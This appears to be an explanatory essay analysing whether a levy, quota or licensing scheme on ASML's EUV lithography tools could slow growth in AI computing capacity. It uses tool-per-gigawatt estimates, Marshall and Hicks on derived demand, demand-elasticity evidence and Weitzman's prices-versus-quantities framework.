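# Can a tax or a limit on chipmaking lithography tools slow the growth of AI computing power?

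## Lithography tools, what they cost, and the ways to restrict them

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that a factory later cuts into chips. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. The processors and memory chips in AI data centres depend on these machines, so a government that wanted to slow the growth of AI computing power could try to tax the machines or limit their number. Whether either measure would work depends heavily on how many machines a given amount of computing power needs and how much they add to its cost.

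### How the tools work and who buys them

Before each exposure the factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The tool then projects the image of a mask, a kind of stencil for one layer of the circuit, onto a small field of the wafer. It steps to the next field and repeats until it has covered the whole disc. Other machines etch away or deposit material along the printed lines, and the wafer comes back for its next layer. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, put the count for a 3 nm wafer at about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 use EUV. (Patel runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. "3 nm" is the trade name of a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip.)

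The finest pattern a tool can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ ÷ NA

The smallest half-pitch a tool can print in one exposure is k₁λ/NA. Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. A DUV immersion tool, the older kind, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises its NA to 1.35. Its limit is therefore about 36 nanometres. An EUV tool uses light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. Working factories stay somewhat above both limits. To print anything finer than its limit, a DUV immersion tool must print one layer in several coarser exposures.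 This is called multi-patterning, and it takes more time, costs more money and causes more defects.

The short wavelength also makes an EUV tool hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It produces the light by hitting droplets of tin with laser pulses until they give off the right wavelength. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which by Patel's account takes many months.

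ASML also sells a newer version with an NA of 0.55, called High-NA. In *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), ASML announced that Intel now uses it in volume production for some layers of one processor family. Chipmakers still use the standard "low-NA" tool for nearly all EUV lithography, and the figures below are for that tool unless they mention High-NA.

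These tools have few buyers. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, name TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, and the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Intel also buys them, and Terafab, the plant Elon Musk is building in Texas, is a new customer. ASML has a smaller Japanese rival, Nikon, in DUV immersion tools, though Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand*, assumed that ASML held most of that market as well.

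### How many tools a gigawatt needs

The AI industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts, the power drawn by a data centre filled with the chips. Patel calculated that one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip generation at the time, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory beside the processors. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and Patel put the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million.

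Patel did not itemise the remainder, but it is easy to reconstruct. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*, an analysis on a small website, gives 10 to 14 EUV layers for TSMC's 5 nm process. The analysis is useful for little more than orders of magnitude. The remainder must be memory, at about five exposures a wafer.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | EUV exposures in all |
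|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 10 to 14 | about 0.07 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 (implied) | about 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

About two-fifths of the EUV lithography needed for an AI data centre's chips is used to make memory, so a restriction on lithography tools would affect SK Hynix and Micron as well as TSMC.

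Patel assumed that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, one tool therefore makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 590,000 exposures. Making two million exposures in a year would take 3.4 tools, which Patel gave as three and a half.

The figure is 3.5 tools per gigawatt per year, because the same tools can make another gigawatt's worth of chips each year. Patel estimated that 250 to 300 EUV tools were already at work in chip factories. At this ratio, they could supply some 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips, but much of their capacity goes to other chips, such as those for phones and personal computers.

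### Two cost shares, and a third that looks quite different

Three and a half tools cost about $1.2 billion, at $300 million to $400 million each. The finished data centre costs about $50 billion, so the tools' cost share (their fraction of the total cost) is 2.4%.

The 2.4% figure charges the whole price of the tools to their first year of output, but EUV tools last for many years. Volume production with them began around 2020, and Patel's projection for 2030 still counts the machines from that time as working. Over ten years, the same $1.2 billion supports ten gigawatts, which reduces the charge to $120 million per gigawatt, or 0.24%. Financing raises this share to 0.4%, since repaying $1.2 billion at 10% interest in ten equal annual payments takes about $195 million a year. Servicing adds to that. A few tenths of a per cent is therefore the better guide to how a higher tool price would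 affect the cost of computing power, while the 2.4% measures the cash needed before production starts.

Patel also said that lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip, but that is a share of a much smaller total than the $50 billion. The 30% is a share of what the factory spends on making the chip, and it covers all 70 or so lithography layers, including the DUV ones. The $50 billion also covers memory, networking, buildings and power equipment, along with the profit margins of Nvidia, TSMC and every other company in the chain. If a 3 nm wafer cost $10,000 to make, for example, the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt would cost $550 million. Lithography would account for 30% of that, or $165 million, which is about 0.3% of the cost of the data centre.

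Both shares are correct and they matter to different people. An engineer at TSMC who is choosing how to pattern a layer sees lithography as one of the largest items in the budget and has good reason to economise on it. A cloud company deciding whether to build another data centre will hardly notice it. (Industry writing also uses "lithography intensity", which Patel and Ahmad define as lithography's share of spending on chip-factory equipment. For flash storage they put it at only 10% to 12%.)

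### Why 75 wafers an hour, when the rating is 230

The weakest figure in Patel's calculation is the tool's speed, 75 wafers an hour. That is about a third of the speed of ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, which handles 230 wafers an hour according to Live in the Future. The previous model handles 160.

Most of the gap probably comes from dose, the light energy the photoresist receives per unit area. The rating of 230 wafers an hour assumes a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Chipmakers often use considerably more on their finest layers because a low dose leaves ragged lines. With a light source of fixed power, a higher dose requires a slower scan. Dose would have to roughly triple to account for the whole drop from 230 wafers an hour to 75, so other things presumably contribute. Older machines lower the fleet's average, and running tools lose time to test wafers, repeated exposures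 and gaps between batches. Patel did not explain the figure, and said that the estimate left out improvements in throughput "for simplicity's sake".

Live in the Future instead takes the ratings nearly at face value, assuming an average of 200 wafers an hour over 7,000 productive hours a year, or 1.4 million exposures per tool. Using that figure in Patel's calculation cuts the requirement from 3.5 tools per gigawatt to 1.4, and the two cost shares to about 1% and 0.1%. The throughput estimate is surely too high, because it assumes the catalogue dose for every layer. The true requirement should lie between 1.4 and 3.5 tools per gigawatt, and it will gradually fall as ASML raises the power of its light source, which Patel expects to go from 500 watts to 1,000.

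This uncertainty matters a good deal for a limit on the number of tools. Each tool kept out of factories would remove about 0.3 gigawatts of new AI compute a year at Patel's speed, or about 0.7 at the faster one. The uncertainty hardly matters for a tax, because the tools' share of the cost is tiny at either speed.

### Output, orders and prices at the end of 2026

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV tools and about 130 DUV immersion tools. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. These increases would bring EUV capacity to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. A September Reuters report published by KSL, *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, gives similar numbers, with at least 80 tools in 2027 and ASML looking for ways to exceed 110 in 2028. At this rate, each year's new tools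 add roughly a quarter to the installed fleet.

In March Patel expected ASML to reach a little over 100 tools a year only by the end of the decade, and argued that its suppliers, above all the optics maker Zeiss, could not grow much faster. ASML's own plan now reaches that level about two years sooner. According to KSL, JPMorgan analysts who met the company's finance chief reported instead that the limit is how fast ASML can assemble the machines, and that the supply chain can keep up. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that ASML expects to manage both 30% increases without new cleanrooms. To expand further in later years, ASML began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

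Demand has grown faster still. According to van Gerven's *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (2026), ASML could meet only about half of customer demand during the Covid chip boom. In April its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised to avoid a repeat "by all possible means". By July orders for low-NA EUV tools nearly filled 2027, and the company already held a significant number for 2028, according to a transcript of its earnings call, Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October Fouquet conceded that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and even 2030. In the third quarter ASML sold 113 new lithography systems of all kinds and kept a gross margin of 57.5%.

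Despite the long queue, the price of EUV tools has so far risen less than it could have. Patel says that the first ones sold for $150 million and that the price will be around $400 million by 2028, while the machines' capability has more than doubled. Patel thinks ASML has never raised the price by more than the tool improved. That may be changing. In July, The Information reported that ASML was discussing higher EUV prices with TSMC and planned to charge 10% more for DUV tools, and that TSMC was resisting both, as relayed by 华尔街见闻's *报道：阿斯麦计划对芯片制造设备涨价*. On the July call, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, agreed that current conditions leave more room to raise prices than before. Any increase will take time to show because customers order so far ahead. High-NA tools already cost more than €350 million (about $410 million) each, which TSMC considers too high for mass production, according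 to 杨's *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对*.

### Levy, quota and licence

A government could intervene in this market in three ways. One is a levy, a tax on each tool sold or used, which sets the extra cost and lets buyers decide how many tools to buy. For a chipmaker, it has the same effect as a price rise by ASML, except that the money goes to a government. A levy on sales would affect only new machines, whereas an annual charge on use would also cover machines already installed.

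A quota is a legal limit on how many tools anyone may make, sell or use in a given period. The law fixes the number, and the price adjusts. Counting tools is an imprecise way to limit chip output, because the newer model prints over 40% more wafers an hour than its predecessor and ASML earns billions of euros a year from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own. A limit on tools therefore restricts output less tightly than a limit on exposures, though exposures would be harder to check.

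A licence is official permission for a particular transaction. The authority can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Licensing works as a quota only if the authority stops issuing licences after a set number.

Of the three restrictions, only export licences are in use today. No government charges a worldwide levy on lithography tools or caps how many ASML may build. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export its EUV tools and its more advanced DUV immersion tools. Under restrictions that the United States has led since about 2018, it cannot sell EUV tools or its best DUV tools to China. It still sells less capable DUV tools there, and Sterling and Vifflin report that Chinese customers will account for about 20% of its sales this year.

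Export licences control where lithography tools go but don't limit how many are made. While ASML has more orders than it can fill, an EUV tool that it isn't allowed to ship to Shanghai goes to Taiwan or South Korea instead, and the world's total capacity stays about the same. A global levy or quota would have to limit that total, which no lithography restriction has yet tried to do.

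## The case that a tax on tools would barely reduce compute

A tax on lithography tools can slow AI only by raising the price of computing power so that buyers purchase less of it. The case against the tax rests on the tools' small share of a data centre's cost, which means that even a steep tax would hardly change the final price. The theory behind this argument is more than a century old and can be used to estimate roughly how much computing power a given tax would remove.

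### The plasterers' strike

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall asked what happens to house building when plasterers go on strike. Builders hire plasterers because people want houses, so the demand for plasterers is a derived demand, one that exists because of demand for something else. During the strike, builders finish fewer houses, which sell for somewhat more than before, while bricks and timber cost no more. Builders can therefore offer the extra money to any plasterer still willing to work, and if a house can't do without plaster, competition between builders will push the wage up towards the most they can offer.

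Marshall named four conditions under which a cut in supply raises an input's price a great deal. They are also the conditions under which a large rise in price hardly reduces the amount that buyers take, which is what economists mean by inelastic demand:

- No good substitute for the input is available at a moderate price.
- Buyers of the finished product would rather pay much more for it than go without.
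- The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost. Marshall reckoned that a 50% rise in plasterers' wages would add very little to the cost of a house.
- The other inputs become much cheaper when output falls a little. Bricklayers who can't find other work accept lower wages, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

EUV tools are clearly a small part of the cost of AI compute, between a few tenths of a per cent and 2.4%. Other inputs could also become cheaper, since many of their sellers are earning unusually high profits. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again, and prices that high would have room to fall. It is harder to say how much more AI companies would pay before they bought less compute. It is least certain how easily chipmakers could replace EUV tools, because only one company makes them but older DUV tools can print some of the same layers.

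Marshall used the strike to illustrate the short run. Given time, builders find ways to avoid plaster or get tolerable work from people outside the trade, and house buyers settle for less plaster. Marshall thought this substitution limits the power any single input has over the rest.

The blog Conversable Economist gives the valve in a tyre as a more familiar example of a small but necessary input. It adds that customers have little reason to bargain hard over the price of such a part, and rivals have little reason to compete for the business. Lithography fits this description only partly, since TSMC has been resisting ASML's price increases.

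### Hicks's formula

Marshall worked through the mathematics only for inputs that producers always combine in the same proportions. John Hicks, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), derived the general version. Hicks considered a product made from two inputs in a competitive market, where doubling both inputs doubles the output. Here the product is compute, one input is lithography tools, and the other is everything else that goes into a data centre. The result depends on four numbers:

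- k is the tools' cost share.
- s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace tools with other inputs when the tools become relatively dearer. At zero, they can't replace them at all.
- n is the elasticity of demand for compute, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when its price rises by 1%.
- e is the elasticity of supply of the other inputs, the percentage by which sellers offer more of them when their price rises by 1%.

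The elasticity of demand for tools is then

elasticity = [s(n + e) + k·e(n − s)] ÷ [n + e − k(n − s)]

The formula becomes much simpler if buyers can get any amount of the other inputs at the going price. In that case e is infinitely large, the terms without e stop mattering, and what remains is

elasticity = (1 − k)s + k·n

The two terms measure different responses to more expensive tools. The term (1 − k)s measures substitution, where chipmakers use fewer tools for each unit of compute. The term k·n measures lost output. A 1% rise in the price of tools raises the cost of compute by k%, so buyers buy k·n% less of it.

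A tax on tools slows AI only if it leads chipmakers to produce less compute. When they substitute, they buy fewer tools but still make the compute, using more of something else. The formula measures demand for the tools, so it captures both responses, whereas a government trying to slow AI cares about the compute.

A tax reduces compute even less if the supply of the other inputs is not perfectly elastic. If tools make up 2.4% of the cost of compute, nothing can substitute for them, and the demand elasticity for compute (n) is 1.5, then the elasticity of compute with respect to tool prices is 0.036 when the supply elasticity of the other inputs (e) is infinite. When e is 1, it is only 0.015, because the makers of chips, memory and power equipment lower their prices as demand for compute falls, which offsets more than half of the effect.

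### When a small share does not help

Hicks used the formula to check Marshall's conditions. Three of them always hold, but the fourth, that demand for an input is less elastic when its share of costs is smaller, holds only if n is greater than s. In Hicks's words, it is "important to be unimportant" only when consumers can substitute more easily than producers.

In the simple formula, the elasticity is a weighted average of s and n, and the input's share, k, is the weight on n. A smaller share therefore moves the elasticity closer to s. With s = 0.2 and n = 1.5, for example, reducing the share from 30% to 2.4% lowers the elasticity from 0.59 to 0.23. With s = 1 and n = 0.5, the same change raises it from 0.85 to 0.99.

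Economists argued for decades about how to explain this. Maurice (1975), in *On the importance of being unimportant*, analysed it as a paradox. Peirson (1988), in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, called the debate "very confused" and offered a simpler explanation. Hoffman (2009), in *Revisiting Marshall's Third Law*, objected that George Stigler's explanation, which many textbooks repeat, describes a different situation from the one the rule covers. Peirson and Hoffman both accept Hicks's algebra and dispute only the intuition others give for it.

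Lithography's small cost share (k = 2.4%) supports the claim that a moderate tax would hardly change the amount of compute, however easily chipmakers can substitute other inputs for the tools. It doesn't prove that they would keep buying tools at any price, because when k is this small, the elasticity of demand for tools is about equal to the elasticity of substitution.

Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, pointed out that Hicks treated the cost share as constant, although it changes with the input's price unless s equals one. If chipmakers can't replace the tools at all, doubling the tool price raises the tools' cost share from 2.4% to 4.7%. Chirinko and Mallick showed that the formula still works as long as k is the share at the current price. They also concluded that easier substitution does not always make demand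 more elastic, because changing s also changes the cost share. Since the tools are such a small part of total cost, the change in share hardly matters for a modest tax, but it matters a great deal for a very large one.

### Doubling the price of a tool

In an illustrative example, a levy doubles the price of every EUV tool, from about $340 million to $680 million. The example assumes a cost share of 2.4%, no substitution, n = 1.5, and that other inputs are freely available.

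A 100% tax doubles the cost of the tools for one gigawatt from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion, which raises the cost of the data centre by 2.4%, from $50 billion to $51.2 billion. Demand for compute falls to 1.024^(−1.5), or 0.965, of what it was, a drop of 3.5%. The tax would raise about $22 billion on the 65 or so tools that ASML expects to make this year.

Output of AI chips is growing so fast that a 3.5% loss would delay it only briefly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A loss of 3.5% is about a twentieth of a doubling, so the industry would reach any given level of output 14 days later. If output doubled every ten months, the delay would be 16 days. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace the delay would be 12 days.

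With n = 1.5, a levy would have to raise the cost of a gigawatt by 59%, or about $29 billion, to halve the amount of compute. Spread over three and a half tools, that is $8.4 billion per tool, or nearly 25 times the present price.

Even that assumes that the buyer has to recover the levy in one year. If a tool works for ten years, the buyer can spread a single payment over ten times as much compute, so a levy on sales would have to be $84 billion per tool to have the same effect. With interest at 10%, the figure falls to about $52 billion, because a buyer who borrowed that much and repaid it over ten years would pay $8.4 billion a year. The simplest equivalent is an annual charge of $8.4 billion on every working tool.

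### Changing the assumptions

The table shows what happens to the example when one assumption changes at a time. In every row the price of a tool doubles, other inputs are freely available and output doubles every nine months.

| Cost share (k) | Demand for compute (n) | Substitution (s) | Fall in tools demanded | Fall in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 14 days |
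| 2.4% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 5 days |
| 2.4% | 3 | 0 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 28 days |
| 0.4% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2 days |
| 2.4% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 2.9% | 12 days |
| 2.4% | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 10 days |

The row with a cost share of 0.4% is probably the most realistic for a levy on sales, since it spreads the tool's price over ten years with interest. At that share, doubling the tool's price would delay AI compute by about two days.

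Substitution greatly reduces demand for the tools but barely changes the amount of compute. With s = 1, chipmakers want half as many tools, and the loss of compute shrinks from 3.5% to 2.5%. Such a tax would hurt ASML badly but have little effect on AI companies.

The remaining number, n, is hard to measure. The best evidence comes from the market for AI models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Several companies often sell the same open-source model there at different prices, so the researchers could see how use changed when one seller changed its price but the model stayed the same. In 32,539 daily observations, a 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% fewer tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage.

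This estimate overstates how much total use would fall, because a developer who leaves one seller can buy the same model from another. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the whole market's elasticity is "substantially smaller" in the short run. It may well be larger over several years, because firms take time to decide how much to rely on AI.

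Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78. The estimate rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed less potential demand outside the purchases in the data, so it depends a good deal on an unobserved quantity.

Use responded much more to a sale in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* (2026) reports that OpenAI discounted two new models, Terra by up to 60% and Luna by up to 90%. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only about 10% for Sol, a sister model launched the same day and kept at full price. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But roughly three-quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies, so most of the response would disappear if every model became cheaper at once. A tax on tools would also affect every model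 at once, by raising all their costs.

Prices for top AI models have also risen without any obvious drop in demand. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) notes that Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model at twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations. It also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that cloud GPUs are "sold out". The newer models are much better, so this is weak evidence about the effect of price alone, but it does not suggest that a 2.4% rise in costs would drive many buyers away.

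All of this concerns the price of using a model, but the calculation depends on how companies that build data centres respond to the cost of building them, which nobody seems to have measured. Setting n = 1.5 probably overstates the tax's effect over a year or two and could understate it over a decade. Even n = 3 gives a delay of only four weeks.

### A lower level of compute, but the same growth

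The tax delays compute output by two weeks, and the delay does not grow over time. If the tax adds a constant 2.4% to the cost of compute, buyers take 3.5% less than they otherwise would in both 2027 and 2032. Output still grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found it has since 2024.

Growth would slow if it depended on how much computing power already existed, for example because AI companies pay for next year's chips out of this year's revenue. A loss of 3.5% could then compound, but it would still be small compared with growth of 150% a year.

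A fixed dollar tax on each tool would have less effect over time. ASML's newer tools print more wafers, so the tax per wafer falls, and newer chips get more computing out of each wafer. A percentage tax has a similar weakness, because ASML has so far raised its prices by less than its tools have improved.

To slow growth itself, the government would have to keep raising the tax. For output to grow 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would have to fall by another 20% each year relative to the untaxed path. With n = 1.5, the tax would have to raise the price of compute by another 16% every year.

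If a gigawatt still cost $50 billion before tax, the annual charge on each working tool would be $2.3 billion in the first year, $5 billion in the second, $8 billion in the third and nearly $16 billion in the fifth. By the third year the industry would produce about half as much compute as it would without the tax, a delay of nine months. If the government then froze the charge, growth would return to 2.5-fold a year and the delay would stay at nine months.

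### When the tools are already sold out

At the end of 2026, ASML has more orders than it can fill and charges less than its customers would pay, so a moderate tax doesn't reduce the number of tools. The calculation so far has instead assumed that chipmakers can buy as many tools as they want at the going price.

Suppose ASML can build 65 tools and sells them for $350 million each, and the least eager of the 65 buyers would pay up to $1 billion. A levy of $200 million per tool raises the cost to $550 million. All 65 buyers still want their tools, and ASML still builds 65. Some companies that were waiting for a tool at $350 million lose interest at $550 million, but they weren't getting tools anyway. Sales begin to fall only when the levy exceeds $650 million.

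The gap between what buyers pay and what they would pay is unknown, but it could easily be larger than this. Suppose that AI companies want 20% more compute at today's cost than the available tools can produce. With n = 1.5, the cost of a gigawatt would have to rise by 13%, or $6.5 billion, before demand fell to the amount available. Divided among 3.5 tools, that comes to $1.8 billion per tool for each year of use. Any annual charge below that would leave compute output unchanged.

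There is some evidence of this kind of shortage at chip factories. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more capacity, TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps offer 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel thought that factory space and memory were the tighter limits at the time, and that EUV tools would become the main one in 2028 or 2029. If factory space is scarce, buyers bid up the price of wafers and memory, so a tax on tools would still reduce chipmakers' profits before it reduced output.

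A levy could even increase AI compute for a while. EUV tools also print processors for phones and personal computers, and Marshall observed that the different uses of one input compete for it. An annual charge of $1.8 billion comes to about $3,000 for each wafer exposure, or $60,000 for a 3 nm wafer with 20 EUV layers. If that wafer held 600 phone processors, each would cost $100 more. Phone makers would presumably switch to older processes, and AI companies with unmet demand would take over the tools. The increase may be small, because Patel believes most of the capacity that could move from phones and computers to AI has already moved.

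If ASML's expansion catches up with demand, the shortage will end and a tax will start to reduce compute by the small amounts in the table. A tax could also slow that expansion if ASML had to absorb part of the tax, since the company would earn less on each additional tool. This is the most plausible way for a moderate tax to affect a sold-out market, and it would take years to work.

### Very large levies, and substitutes

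Supporters of a levy can reply that the arithmetic is strong evidence only against small taxes, and the correction by Chirinko and Mallick supports them. A levy of $8.4 billion per tool for each year's output would halve the output of compute, because the elasticity rises as the levy increases the tools' share of the cost. At that level, tools account for 39% of the cost of a data centre, and the elasticity is almost 0.6. If it had stayed at 0.036, the price of tools would have had to rise more than 200-million-fold for the same effect.

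Such a levy would be unprecedented for a machine that sells for a few hundred million dollars, though economic theory doesn't rule it out. Its larger weakness is that chipmakers may be able to substitute other inputs for the tools. Hicks described how producers replace an input that has become expensive. They make less of the products that need a lot of it, adopt known methods that were unprofitable before, and look for new ones. A levy of several billion dollars per tool would encourage chipmakers to do all three.

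Substitutes limit how much a tax can reduce compute. Suppose, hypothetically, that chipmakers could avoid EUV altogether by spending an extra $20,000 per wafer, twice the $10,000 used earlier as an example of what a 3 nm wafer costs to make. The 231,000 wafers needed for a gigawatt would then cost $4.6 billion more, and the data centre about 9% more. No tax could raise the cost of compute by more than that, because chipmakers would stop using the taxed tools. With n = 1.5, compute would fall by 12% at most. A tax can halve the output of compute only if avoiding EUV adds at least $29 billion per gigawatt (about $127,000 per wafer), or if chipmakers can't get enough of the substitute.

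A government that accepted all this and still wanted to halve AI compute would need to know n to set the tax rate. The charge of $8.4 billion per tool each year would halve compute only if n is 1.5. If n were 0.75, the same charge would cut compute by 29%, and halving it would take about $22 billion. If n were 3, the charge would cut compute by three-quarters, and $3.7 billion would be enough to halve it.

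## The case that a limit on the number of tools would slow compute

A quota on lithography tools would directly cut the supply of an input chipmakers need, like the plasterers' strike in Marshall's example. If making a gigawatt of AI compute takes 3.5 EUV tools running for a year, and chipmakers have no other way to print the finest layers, an industry with 350 tools can make at most 100 gigawatts a year, however much AI companies are willing to pay.

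### Who wants to restrict ASML's sales

The idea of regulating AI through ASML goes back at least to September 2022, when the policy columnist Yglesias (2022) suggested it in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*. Yglesias argued that a lab that adopts slow and costly safety practices loses ground to labs that don't, and that a country that imposes them on its own labs may lose ground to China. No obvious rule could reach every lab in the world, but Yglesias wrote that "there may be a way: ASML," because the factories that make modern chips all need its EUV tools.

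Most later proposals aim at a halt. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded a nonprofit focused on AI risk, wants countries to stop developing advanced AI and producing advanced AI chips. Governments would also close the most advanced chip factories and buy back existing chips. Krueger thinks a stop gets harder every year, as chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread. An opinion article summarised by AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race* calls for an EU ban on exports of ASML's machines, which "could force the pause we all need". AInauten objects that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if*, proposes extending the ban to the optics that Zeiss makes for EUV tools.

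Other campaigners would let ASML keep selling, but only to approved buyers. The campaign group PauseAI (2025), whose protest in Amsterdam in December 2025 drew about 25 people, wants ASML to supply only customers that bind themselves to a moratorium on superintelligence, let an independent commission verify that they comply, and demand the same of their own business customers. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant in 2026 that the most advanced machines be reserved for organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI development is "peaceful, democratically controlled, sustainable and safe", as reported in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026). Their main target is Musk's Terafab. Van Gerven shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

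Conditions on buyers reduce compute only if large buyers refuse them. As with export licences, any tools that ASML withheld from Terafab would probably go to TSMC or Samsung instead. PauseAI's proposal is much stricter because its third condition would bar TSMC from making chips for any AI company outside the moratorium. If TSMC agreed, it would still get its tools and the supply of chips would keep growing, but there would be limits on how companies could use those chips. If TSMC refused, ASML would have to cut off one of its largest customers.

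Some people want to withhold tools for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, proposes stopping sales to the United States unless Europe gets access to the best American models. If this threat succeeded, ASML would ship as many tools as before.

A cap on production is the only measure of this kind that a government could set to slow growth without ending it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) includes production caps, export controls and licences in a scheme to prevent companies from training dangerously powerful AI systems.

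### Why a cheap but necessary input suits a quota

With no substitution, doubling the price of tools cuts compute by 3.5%, but removing 10% of the tools cuts it by 10%. For buyers to want 10% less, the price of compute must rise by 7.3% (again with a demand elasticity, n, of 1.5), which adds $3.6 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. If the other inputs cost no more than before, the whole increase goes to whoever controls the tools, and a year's use of one tool becomes worth about $1 billion more. A tax on tools is weak because they are a small share of the cost of compute. For the same reason, the price of tools under a quota has to rise enormously before demand falls to match the supply, and the number of tools stays fixed while the price rises.

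ASML's position also makes a quota easier to run. A government would have to count about a hundred machines a year from one manufacturer rather than track millions of chips, and ASML's staff assemble each machine at the customer's factory.

The case is weakest on substitution, because chipmakers may be able to use other inputs in place of the tools. The table shows the effect of a quota that halves the number of tools, using Hicks's elasticity of substitution (s), a cost share of 2.4% and n = 1.5. It assumes that tools limit output to begin with and that other inputs are freely available.

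| Substitution (s) | Fall in compute when tools halve | Cost of using a tool, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 times |
| 0.2 | 22% | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.5% | 2 times |

Even an elasticity of 0.2, which is close to fixed proportions, removes more than half of the quota's effect. Because tools are a small share of the cost of a data centre, chipmakers can spend several times the old tool budget on ways to use fewer tools and raise the total cost only a little. A quota works well only if the elasticity is very near zero, and a moderate tax has little effect at any elasticity.

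### When to fix the quantity and when to fix the price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and quotas in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a government knew exactly how buyers would respond, it could reach the same result with either one. When it doesn't know, a tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. The charge of $8.4 billion per tool each year halves compute only if the guess about n is right. A quota set to halve compute does so whatever n is. Only the value of a tool depends on n, ranging from $3.7 billion a year if n is 3 to $22 billion if it is 0.75.

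Weitzman asked which kind of error does more damage. Suppose a government believes 100 gigawatts of new AI compute a year is best, and sets a levy that it expects to hold compute to that amount. Buyers then turn out to value each gigawatt at $10 billion more than the government thought. If the value of one more gigawatt falls by $0.5 billion with each gigawatt added, new compute rises to 120 gigawatts a year under the levy, whereas a quota would have kept it at 100.

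The best amount now depends on how fast the harm from each extra gigawatt rises:

- If it rises by only $0.1 billion with every gigawatt added, the best amount is about 117 gigawatts. The levy overshoots slightly and costs society $3 billion, while the quota is far too strict and costs $83 billion.
- If it rises by $2 billion with every gigawatt, the best amount is 104. The quota costs only $20 billion, and the levy costs $320 billion.

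Weitzman's general result, written for this case, is

advantage of a tax over a quota = σ²(V − H) ÷ 2V²

V is how steeply the value of an extra gigawatt falls, H is how steeply its harm rises, and σ² is the variance of the government's error about what buyers will pay. A quota is better if H is greater than V, and otherwise a tax is better, regardless of σ².

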